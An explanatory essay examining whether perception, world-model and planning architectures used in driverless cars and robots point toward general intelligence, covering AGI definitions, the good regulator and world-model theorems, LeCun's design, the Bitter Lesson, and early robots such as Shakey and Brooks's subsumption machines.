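# Whether integrated cognitive architectures for robots and vehicles point toward general intelligence

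## What the architectures are and what is claimed for them

Driverless cars and many robots run on software that turns sensor readings into movement many times a second. The software recognises what surrounds the machine, estimates where everything is and how it moves, predicts what may happen next, chooses a course of action and carries it out. Some researchers hold that the way these machines combine perception, memory, planning and control contains design principles for general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. An AI system with that ability is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

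The idea is appealing because people and animals also perceive, remember, plan and act with one integrated system, and a machine operating in a street or a kitchen faces some of the problems that brains evolved to solve. Versions of the idea range from the modest claim that robots and minds share some principles to the bold claim that a good enough robot architecture, given enough data, would become generally intelligent. Evidence for the modest claim may not support the bold one.

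### From the ball to the brake

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a ball rolling into the street to illustrate the hard part of driving. A car might be travelling at 50 km/h past a row of parked vehicles when the ball appears.

Perception comes first. The camera produces a grid of pixels, and the lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, produces a cloud of points. Software groups the pixels and points into objects and labels them "parked van", "kerb" and "ball".

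One frame contains no speed, and every reading carries some error, so the next step, state estimation, merges successive readings into a running estimate of where the ball is and how fast it moves. A common method projects the last estimate forward and then corrects it with the new measurement:

new estimate = projection + K × (measurement − projection)

The weight K lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the sensor is more reliable relative to the projection. If the projection puts the ball 2.0 metres from the kerb, the sensor reads 2.4 metres and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 2.2 metres. The software also estimates the car's own position, often by matching sensor readings against a stored map.

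The vehicle uses these estimates to predict that, over the next few seconds, the ball will cross the lane and the van will stay put. The most important prediction is that a child may run after the ball, even though no sensor has detected one. Yu and colleagues call slowing down at this point an "anticipatory judgment" and contrast it with a reflex that links perception directly to control.

The planning stage compares slowing down with keeping the same speed. Let p be the probability that a child follows, C the loss from hitting the child and D the loss from slowing unnecessarily. If slowing would prevent the collision, it is the better choice whenever pC is greater than D, and C is so large that a small p is enough. Slowing early also shortens the distance needed to stop. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about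 5 metres from 30 km/h.

The planner outputs a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The controller turns this into brake pressure and steering angle, compares the car's actual speed with the planned one and corrects the difference. By then new sensor readings have arrived and the cycle starts again.

Engineers divide the work between these stages differently. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) treats prediction as a separate module, while *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, includes it in perception, along with detection and tracking.

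CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a real incident close to the textbook case. In a video from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, two small dogs chase a ball out past parked vehicles with children behind them, and the car brakes suddenly for the first dog. That is good driving, but a dog in plain view is reason enough to brake, so the video doesn't show whether the software gave any weight to children it had not yet detected.

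### Architectures, world models and end-to-end training

The standard definition of a cognitive architecture comes from Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*. It covers whatever stays constant in an intelligent system over time and across domains: its memory stores, the format of their contents, and the processes that use and change those contents. Langley and colleagues compare the architecture to a building's permanent foundation, roof and rooms, and knowledge to the furniture, which the owner can replace. In a driving system, the fact that children run after balls is knowledge, while a long-term memory that the planner can consult before the car reaches the ball is part of the architecture. So anyone who says that a driving system needs only more data to become generally intelligent is saying that its architecture is already complete.

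An integrated cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation by which one system's perception, memory, planning and control work together. Engineers may design it by hand, or much of it may form during training. Langley and colleagues left neural networks out of their review because they judged that none had shown enough breadth, though few would exclude them today.

A world model is an internal model that predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Predicting the effects of its actions helps the system plan. A car deciding whether to brake, for example, needs to compare where each choice would put it if a child stepped out. Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture built around such a model. The driving industry uses the term more loosely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it for the large network behind the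 company's driving, simulation and evaluation software, while *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) uses it for a generator of synthetic traffic scenes. Arguments about general intelligence mostly concern the predictor a system uses while acting.

In a modular system, perception, prediction, planning and control are separate parts with defined interfaces. Engineers can test and replace each part, and when the car fails they can find the one at fault, but information gets lost between the parts. If the interface can describe a ball only as a "small moving obstacle", the planner has no hint that a child might be following it, however sharp the camera image. An end-to-end system avoids this because it is trained as one network, from sensor input to action. Training adjusts every layer to reduce errors in the final action, so the network learns which details to pass on. This makes it much harder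 to find out why the car took a particular action, such as braking.

The contrast is less clear than it sounds. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and notes that many systems with that label keep considerable internal structure. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo treats end-to-end as a way of training, not an architecture. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he is quoted as saying in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI.

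Waymo's own system shows what he means. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. A third uses both outputs to generate the trajectory, and during training the error signal passes back through all three. A separate safety layer then checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains. The counterpart in robotics is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is one family of these models.

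### What counts as general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier proposals and made this a principle in *Position: Levels of AGI*. Their scheme, from Google DeepMind, grades systems by performance and breadth. "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required. Morris and colleagues allow, however, that a system might need a body to acquire some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks demand.

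In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI against the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt a psychological theory of human abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories; both models are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition does not state whether a system must also act on its own or need only perform on request, a gap that matters for robots.

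Two later frameworks differ in how much importance they give to physical action. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties and compares a system's score on each with those of a sample of adults. It includes control of "a body or robotic actuators" only as one ability within the faculty of generating outputs. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) instead sets "physical artificial general intelligence" as the goal, which makes reliable action in the physical world a requirement. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade breadth on five levels instead of dividing systems into narrow and general, and the highest level covers every human cognitive task in every domain.

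Older proposals differ on whether general intelligence includes physical work. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which could include plumbing, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it to. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, proposed five test tasks, including working as a cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

Two imaginary systems show how much the choice matters. The first has no body but matches educated adults at everything a person can do through a screen. The second is a robot that cooks, cleans and drives as well as any adult but cannot do algebra or write a report.

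| Definition | Physical skill | Screen-only system | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Adds generality, not required | Qualifies | Fails |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Excluded | Qualifies | Fails |
| Burnell and colleagues | One listed ability among many | Unclear | Fails |
| Marcus's five tasks | One task of the five | Misses the kitchen | Passes only the kitchen |
| Physical AGI, in *Physical AI* | Required | Fails | Meets the physical part |

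The title question therefore has no single answer. If physical skill is part of general intelligence, then some architecture for perceiving and acting must be too, more or less by definition. If it is not, the case for robot architectures depends on evidence that building or training them produces the other abilities. The robot's column is more instructive because the robot does badly under nearly every definition. It still does not qualify when physical skill is counted, even though that criterion excludes the screen-only system.

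### Four claims and how to test them

The strongest claim, sufficiency, is that an architecture built for robots or vehicles would become generally intelligent with enough data, computing power or knowledge. This claim would gain support if engineers gave such an architecture more experience without changing its design, and it became competent well beyond its original domain, for example going from driving to loading a dishwasher to keeping accounts. It would lose support if the architecture improved only within its training domain, or if it needed a new component for every new domain.

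Borrowed components make these architectures harder to assess. Waymo's system can treat a burning vehicle ahead as a reason to turn round, and Waymo credits this partly to Gemini's "extensive world knowledge". That knowledge came from outside driving, so it is poor evidence of what a driving architecture can do.

Three developers of the cognitive architectures ACT-R, Soar and Sigma come close to making the sufficiency claim in an article for The Conversation. They present the Common Model of Cognition as a guide toward AGI. The model is a consensus outline of a human-like mind, with perception, action, working memory and long-term stores of skills and facts. Their example is Rosie, a Soar-based program that learned 60 puzzles and games from English instructions and learned to direct a mobile robot on deliveries and patrols. However, the model draws more on research into human minds than on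 robotics, and they concede that a fundamentally different design might work.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis disputes the claim for world models in particular. He holds that prediction is necessary but not sufficient, because a forecast cannot settle conflicts between goals. In the ball example, a world model can supply p but not how much weight C and D should get. He still calls autonomous systems the "ultimate stage" of AI and proposes his own modular architecture, so his objection is to treating prediction and scale as sufficient.

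The necessity claim is that no system becomes generally intelligent without sensing and acting in a world. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts it forward as a hypothesis because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. That is weak support, since those examples all evolved and have much else in common. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds a mechanism, which is that agents gain knowledge through exploration, handling things and feedback instead of passively taking in data. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that human concepts have roots in bodily experience but judges that the strong claim about disembodied systems goes further than the evidence supports.

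Persistent failures on cognitive tasks would favour the claim that general intelligence requires a body if they disappeared once a system learned by acting, with the amount of data held equal. A single bodiless system that met a non-physical definition of general intelligence would refute the claim. Two issues need to be settled before any test. The first is whether a digital world counts, since a software agent that reads a screen and clicks buttons also senses and acts. The second is whether a success can be dismissed as simulation. *NeuroAI and Beyond* distinguishes "simulated" from "actual" general intelligence, and a defender could use that distinction to dismiss any success, however broad, so no performance test could refute that version of the claim.

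The weaker, shared-principles claim is that principles found in robots and vehicles, such as world models and layered planning, recur in any general intelligence. Mohan Sridharan, a robotics researcher at Edinburgh, defends something close to it in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*. He wants robot builders to return to principles that early AI pioneers drew from human cognition, such as planning at several levels of detail and learning step by step through interaction, with deep networks as one tool among many. In his group's work on teamwork between agents, such a design beat leading methods while using 5,000 training examples instead of several hundred thousand. This is evidence of efficiency on one kind of problem, but hardly of generality.

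Convergence would be better evidence, for instance if networks that had never controlled a body turned out to contain predictive models and layered plans, and lost their breadth of ability when experimenters disabled those models and plans. Highly general systems without any such structure would count against the claim. The claim also needs precise wording, because even a thermostat has a feedback loop. According to Understanding AI, Tesla and the British company Wayve instead expect simple networks at large scale to beat more elaborate structures.

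These positions also attract money. Wayve raised $1 billion, and Understanding AI suggests that it and Tesla play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like radically new approaches. Waymo uses its safety record to sell rides, so it has reason to stress the parts it can check separately. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced "the ChatGPT moment for physical AI", as Harvey (2026) reports in *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking*, while presenting one of his company's products. None of these companies is claiming here to have built general intelligence. Sifakis regards the whole push to scale up as a business strategy presented as science.

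The last claim, the test claim, is that driving or doing housework as well as a person requires general intelligence, so success would demonstrate it. Marcus's kitchen task suggests something similar, but he proposed it alongside four others, and Morris and colleagues doubt that passing even all five would be enough. Yu and colleagues make a related argument that full autonomy in cars needs human-like social judgment, and that this level remains largely out of reach for current systems. If they are right, cars that drive as well as people should also show judgment on unfamiliar problems away from the road. A car that matched human drivers but could do nothing else would refute the test claim.

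Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human at the wheel, which seems to be early evidence against the claim that driving as well as a person requires general intelligence. A defender of the claim can reply that the cars rely on detailed maps of the cities they serve, whereas a licensed adult can drive in an unfamiliar town. The strength of the evidence depends on whether "as well as a person" means as safely on the same streets or anywhere a person could drive.

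## Theoretical arguments about integration and world models

### The case for studying whole systems

The idea that intelligence lies in how the parts work together long predates driverless cars. In his 1973 paper *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, criticised psychologists for studying one phenomenon at a time and using each experiment to settle an either-or question, such as whether people search their memory item by item or all at once. Newell admired the experiments but doubted that thirty more years of them would produce an account of the mind. He wanted researchers to build complete models of how a person does a task, to study one complex task in full, and to write a single program that could do many tasks.

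One argument for integration is that a component's value depends on the rest of the system. Suppose one detector finds 99% of pedestrians but needs a second for each image, while another finds 95% in a tenth of a second. The slow detector scores higher on a test of perception, but a car doing 50 km/h travels 14 metres before it produces a result. The fast detector processes ten images in that second, and state estimation can merge the results, so a pedestrian missed in one image may be detected in the next. Which detector is better therefore depends on the tracker, the planner and the brakes.

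Pat Langley applied Newell's argument to AI in *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems* (2006). The field had split into specialities such as vision, planning and learning, and he argued that cognitive architectures were an important path back to general systems. Langley wanted closer integration than connecting finished modules would give. In an architecture, the modules share memories and a way of representing knowledge, so each design decision constrains the others. He illustrated this with his own architecture, ICARUS, and a simulated car driving through a city.

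This is persuasive as advice on research method, and it gives the shared-principles claim some support, since any system with many abilities has to coordinate them. But it is not a reason to prefer an organisation that comes from robots. Newell suggested chess as the complex task and a whole intelligence test for the single program, and neither needs a body. Calling something an "important path", as Langley does, is also a much weaker claim than calling it sufficient.

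In a current version of the argument, Sifakis holds that AI now supplies the building blocks of intelligent systems but not the engineering principles for combining them. His architecture arranges three modules around a shared knowledge base. One turns sensor data into a description of the world, another predicts and plans, and a third monitors the machine's own condition, so that a battery level below 15% creates a new goal of recharging. He argues that good components do not guarantee a good system, and cites a fleet of driverless cars that blocked an intersection for hours while each car followed its own program.

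Sifakis applies the same architecture to a self-driving car and to a program that handles messages. This is weak evidence of generality because he does so only on paper, and his categories are broad enough to describe a police officer too. An outline that fits every agent does little to help distinguish a generally intelligent agent from a narrow one.

### The good regulator theorem

Newell, Langley and Sifakis argue from experience of building and studying systems. A proof that every sufficiently capable agent must contain a particular part, usually taken to be a world model, would be a much stronger argument. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces attempts at such a proof back to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), whose title states its conclusion.

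A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. For example, the temperature of a room may depend on the weather and on what the regulator does. The regulator can keep the room at 20 degrees by heating it in cold weather, cooling it in hot weather, and doing nothing in mild weather. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable.

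Conant and Ashby's proof uses the fact that entropy falls when probability moves from a rare outcome to a more common one. If a regulator sometimes heats and sometimes cools in the same weather, with different results, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action that gives the more common result. The best regulators therefore produce one outcome for each state of the system, and the simplest of them also use one action for each state. For the room, such a regulator heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather, and cools in hot weather. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

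This is a very weak sense of "model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the mapping can assign the same action to every state. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the best and simplest regulator does nothing, and by this definition its inactivity is a model of the weather. The measure of success is also odd, because a room stuck at 50 degrees has zero entropy, so it counts as perfect regulation. And the regulator in the proof can read the state of the system directly, so it does not need to predict anything.

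In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) generalises the complaint, arguing that the definition of an internal model is so permissive that it covers systems that use none, so the theorem gives no evidence that agents need one. Other researchers have tried to rescue the intuition that they do. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) adds an information bottleneck. If the regulator has to compress its observations into a limited memory before it learns its goal, the best memory is a model of the system. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model, and show that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having one. This result concerns how an observer can interpret a machine, and it applies even to a thermostat.

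The 1970 theorem therefore supports none of the four claims about robot architectures, even though it is often cited as proof that intelligent agents need world models. Wentworth's repair, however, suggests that a better theorem would need to be about an agent that has to be ready for many goals.

### What a general agent must have learned

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind built their theorem on that requirement. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), the conference version, examines how much someone can work out about an agent's world from its choices alone if the agent does well at enough different goals.

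The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. The agent is a deterministic policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action.

A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple goals in sequence or as alternatives. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, on every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. With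 δ = 0.2, it succeeds at least 80% as often. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for every such transition. These probabilities together are a world model in the sense that matters for planning, because they are enough to simulate the environment. The error shrinks as the agent copes with deeper goals, and roughly halves each time n quadruples. Even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model if it can handle very deep goals.

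The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Imagine a warehouse robot at the foot of a wet ramp, where driving up succeeds with probability 0.3. Its goal has two alternatives. It can flash a green light and then reach the top at most r times in 100 tries, or flash a red light and then reach the top more than r times in 100 tries. Nobody needs to watch the tries, since the colour of the light already shows which bet the robot has taken. The chances follow from the binomial distribution:

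| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Red |
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Red |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Green |
| 31 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Green |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Green |

The experimenter raises r from 0 and watches for the first green light. A perfect agent switches at r = 30. The estimate is the switching point minus 0.5, divided by the number of tries, which gives 0.295, while the true value is 0.3.

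An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.2, it may choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. At r = 29, green is 86% as likely to succeed as red, so an early switch is possible, but at r = 28 it is only 60% as likely. By r = 31 the agent has to choose green. The switch therefore falls at 29, 30 or 31, which puts the estimate between 0.285 and 0.305. The general formula gives a looser bound, with a guaranteed error of about 0.05 for this goal, which has depth 201 (two steps for each try and one for the light).

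For agents with only one-step goals, by contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. To reach the top of the ramp in one step, the robot needs to know only which action is most likely to get there. The best action is the same whether the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The theorem is therefore compatible with reflexes, and with some of what Rodney Brooks meant when he argued that a robot can use the world as its own best model. It rules out only an agent that handles long chains of goals without encoding how its world behaves.

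Richens and colleagues also ran a small experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The experiment shows that the recovery method works, but the agents planned with an explicit learned model from the start, so it cannot show that a network without a designed model acquires one.

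### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not require the world model to be a separate module. The information is in the policy, which may be one network with billions of weights, and Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise counts models that predict observations and actions jointly as world models, so one network can be both world model and policy. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), agents built on language models often have partial world models scattered across prompts, network weights, stored documents, tools and controller code, which makes these models hard to inspect or update.

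The theorem also does not require a body. Its states could be positions in a street, chess positions or pages in a web browser. The theorem therefore cannot show that acting in a world is necessary. If a browser counts as a world, every agent in the theorem acts in a world by definition, and if only physical worlds count, the theorem does not bear on the claim.

The guarantee is also weakest for rare events, which can matter most in driving. For an event with probability 0.001, the permitted error at depth 201 with δ = 0.2 is about 0.0035, more than three times the probability itself. In the ramp test, a perfect agent flashes green at r = 0 for any probability below about 0.7%, so the test gives the same result for a one-in-a-thousand event as for an impossible one. This is because ignoring such an event barely changes the success rate. A child running after a ball may be such an event. The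 theorem's goals count successes without weighing how bad the failures are, so an agent can meet them while learning little about rare disasters.

Real streets break several other assumptions, some of which can be relaxed. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. A randomising robot might flash either colour, so the experimenter looks for the point where green becomes more likely than red. With δ = 0.2, the robot must favour any bet whose chance of success exceeds 0.625, which puts the switch on the ramp between r = 28 and r = 31. The guaranteed error for 100 tries rises from about 0.05 to about 0.08. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need only be competent at a much smaller set of goals, each with only two alternatives.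 The environment must still be finite and have fixed probabilities, and a city where drivers adapt to robotaxis meets neither condition.

A bigger gap is that the agent in the theorem is general across goals in one fixed world, whereas general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar worlds. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt fills part of this gap by showing that an agent which adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a LessWrong post, gives the intuition that to keep controlling an outcome while other things change, the agent needs to know what influences the outcome, what influences those influences, and so on. Suppose wet roads and slow traffic always appear together in a car's home town. The car can predict well there from the pattern alone, but to cope with a town where drivers ignore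 the rain, it needs to know which one causes the other.

This is the best theoretical support for the shared-principles claim, at least for world models, though it has little bearing on layered planning. Any support it gives to the sufficiency claim is limited to a single environment. Richens and colleagues note that learning a small set of simple tasks can, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to do any task in the same environment. For a driving system, that environment is the road. Its transitions cover braking, skidding and other drivers' reactions, so however competent the system became at goals on the road, it would not have to learn how a dishwasher works.

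### LeCun's design

Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build world models explicitly, because an agent must learn one anyway. Yann LeCun had already proposed such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper he wrote while chief AI scientist at Meta. His design has six modules, illustrated here with a ball rolling into the street.

| Module | Function | When the ball appears |
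|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task | Directs perception to the kerb and the gaps between vehicles |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Locates the ball, the van and the car |
| World model | Fills in what perception missed and predicts the results of possible actions | Predicts a possible child, and where the car would be if it braked |
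| Cost | Scores predicted states, using a fixed part and a trained part that forecasts later costs | Gives a very high cost to hitting a child and a low one to a sudden stop |
| Short-term memory | Holds past, current and predicted states with their costs | Stores the ball's path and the planned braking |
| Actor | Proposes actions and improves them | Finds how hard to brake |

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module adds up the cost of those states. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total and repeats the cycle until the total stops falling. It sends only the first action to the motors and then plans again. Engineers have long used the same method, model predictive control, in factories and robots. LeCun's version also learns the model and much of the cost from data.

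If every module is a smooth function, the actor can calculate how the total cost changes with each action instead of guessing which adjustment will help. For example, a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, and the actor chooses its deceleration b over the next two seconds. The world model predicts a final speed of 14 − 2b. The cost is b² for discomfort plus half the square of the final speed for danger. At b = 0 the cost is 98 and its slope is −28, so more braking helps. Increasing b by a tenth of the slope's size gives b = 2.8 and a cost of about 43. Another step gives b = 3.9 and a cost of about 34, and b eventually settles near 4.7, where the cost is about 33.

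This planning takes time, so LeCun includes a fast mode in which the actor goes straight from perception to action. Practice can turn the results of slow planning into fast responses, much as a learner driver eventually stops thinking about the clutch. He also wants planning at several levels, with coarse predictions over minutes at the high level and detailed predictions over fractions of a second at the low level. The predictor, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, forecasts an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel. When predicting the ball's motion, for example, it could ignore the leaves moving in a tree. Meta has since built a predictor of this type, V-JEPA 2, and used it to control robot arms.

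Sifakis objects that a forecast cannot settle conflicts between goals. LeCun's design partly answers this by leaving those conflicts to the cost module. But someone still has to set the module's weights, and a single number may be a poor way to represent a conflict such as the one between obeying a traffic law and making way for an ambulance.

The configurator matters most for the sufficiency claim. LeCun supposes that one world model serves every task and that the configurator adjusts it for each, so switching from driving to loading a dishwasher would depend on this module. The configurator would also have to break large tasks into smaller ones, and LeCun leaves open how it could learn to do that. The proposal is therefore a serious candidate for a general architecture, but its most general part is missing. It also shows how a designer would apply the shared-principles claim. But LeCun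 took the planning method from control engineering, so its use in his design is not independent evidence that every intelligent system needs it.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

The Richens theorem may also imply that nobody needs to design a world model, if training for broad competence always produces one. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, had already given a historical reason for leaving such structure out.

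Sutton saw the same pattern several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a more general method that could exploit cheaper computing overtook them. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human knowledge of the game. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same. Speech recognition moved from knowledge of words and the vocal tract to statistics and then to deep learning, and computer vision researchers stopped designing edges and features by hand. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the methods that keep improving with more computing power. He argued that researchers should build in methods for discovering the complexity of the world and leave out their own ideas about space, objects and other agents.

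Rodney Brooks, whose robots had done without internal models, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. The designers of the convolutional networks that won in computer vision had built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the image. People also chose the network structures and prepared the huge sets of labelled images. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count all the resources used, including energy and human work.

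Later research weakened his main example. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained vision transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. So the built-in knowledge made up for a shortage of data and wasn't needed once there was enough.

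This fits machine learning researcher Max Welling's reply in *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019), which agreed that computing power had driven much of the progress but argued that data mattered just as much. A Go program can generate unlimited games because the rules provide a perfect simulator. Driving has no perfect simulator and endless rare situations, so Welling expected systems to need models of how the world works to handle cases far from their training data. His argument for structure rests on rare events, where the Richens theorem is weakest because an agent can succeed in ordinary cases without learning about them.

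Sutton's essay is a strong argument against the version of the sufficiency claim that relies on hand-designed architectures, since a fixed design may be what stops improving. It gives some support to the version that Tesla and Wayve seem to favour, a simple network trained on ever more data. But in all of Sutton's cases, a general method beat specialised ones within a single field, such as chess or speech. None involves a system that mastered one field and then became competent in others.

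Sutton does not oppose architecture as such. Search needs some way to predict the result of each move, and *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022) proposes that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share an outline of an intelligent agent. Its four components are perception, decision-making, internal evaluation and a world model, and LeCun's design has all of them. Sutton and LeCun agree that these fields share principles, but disagree about how much a designer should build into the components in advance.

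## Architectures designed by hand, from Shakey to the DARPA Urban Challenge

Engineers have been building structure into robots since the 1960s, and their machines show what hand-made designs can do. A working machine proves that its design was enough for the tasks it performed. To judge the sufficiency claim, we need to know how many kinds of task one design could handle and how much its engineers had to write for each new task.

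### Shakey

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, between 1966 and 1972. It moved around a few rooms containing large blocks, and its vision programs recognised boxes, doorways and the corners of rooms. According to *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), it could do tasks that required planning, finding a route and rearranging simple objects.

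The software followed a cycle called sense-plan-act. Suppose someone wanted a box moved to the next room. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, described the world as a list of facts, such as "the box is in room 1" and "door A joins rooms 1 and 2". For each action, it also listed the facts that had to hold beforehand and those the action would change. Pushing the box through door A would put it in room 2, but only if the robot and the box were already at the door. STRIPS turned any conditions that didn't yet hold into new goals and worked backwards until it reached an action the robot could take at once. The resulting plan was to go to the box, push it to the door and push it through.

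A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics* explains that PLANEX called routines such as "navigate to", which searched for a path across the room and then called simpler routines that drove the motors. PLANEX also tracked the current state of the world and compared it with what the remaining actions required.

The planner, STRIPS, was general in that it worked on any problem someone could write down as facts and actions. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) also showed how to store a successful plan with variables in place of the particular boxes and rooms, so that Shakey could reuse it elsewhere. But STRIPS could only arrange actions that programmers had already written. Sorting fruit would have required new vision programs, new movement routines and an arm, which Shakey lacked. Shakey also needed its surroundings to stay still,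 because little except a collision could interrupt it as it moved from one place to the next. Its most portable part was the planning software, which programmers later used on many problems that didn't involve robots.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks thought the sense-plan-act cycle itself was the mistake. At MIT in the 1980s he built robots from layers, each connecting sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer steered it away from obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third sent it toward distant places. Higher layers could override signals in the lower ones, but the lower layers kept running, so the robot would still avoid people if the upper layers failed. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture. Another MIT robot, Herbert, roamed the offices collecting empty drink cans.

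In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that AI researchers did the hardest part of the work themselves when they reduced the world to the relevant facts, such as "box" and "doorway", and left the program only a search. He also noted that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, but only about half a billion more to reach humans. He inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move about and react. He concluded that researchers should build complete creatures with simple abilities, test them in the real world and add one layer at a time. He argued that such a creature needs no central model because it can sense the world again whenever necessary.

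The evolutionary argument is weak. Evolution was not directed at producing reasoning, so reasoning could equally have appeared late because it was difficult to evolve or seldom useful. The point about abstraction is much stronger, and it applies to every system in this section whose designers chose the categories in advance.

The philosopher David Kirsh replied in the same year with *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*. He accepted that a robot can do without concepts when the present scene determines what to do next, but argued that much of what people do depends on things they cannot currently sense, such as absent objects, future events and other people's intentions. One example is a child who may follow a ball into the street. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS*, add that a purely reactive robot does not combine sensor readings over time or use prior knowledge.

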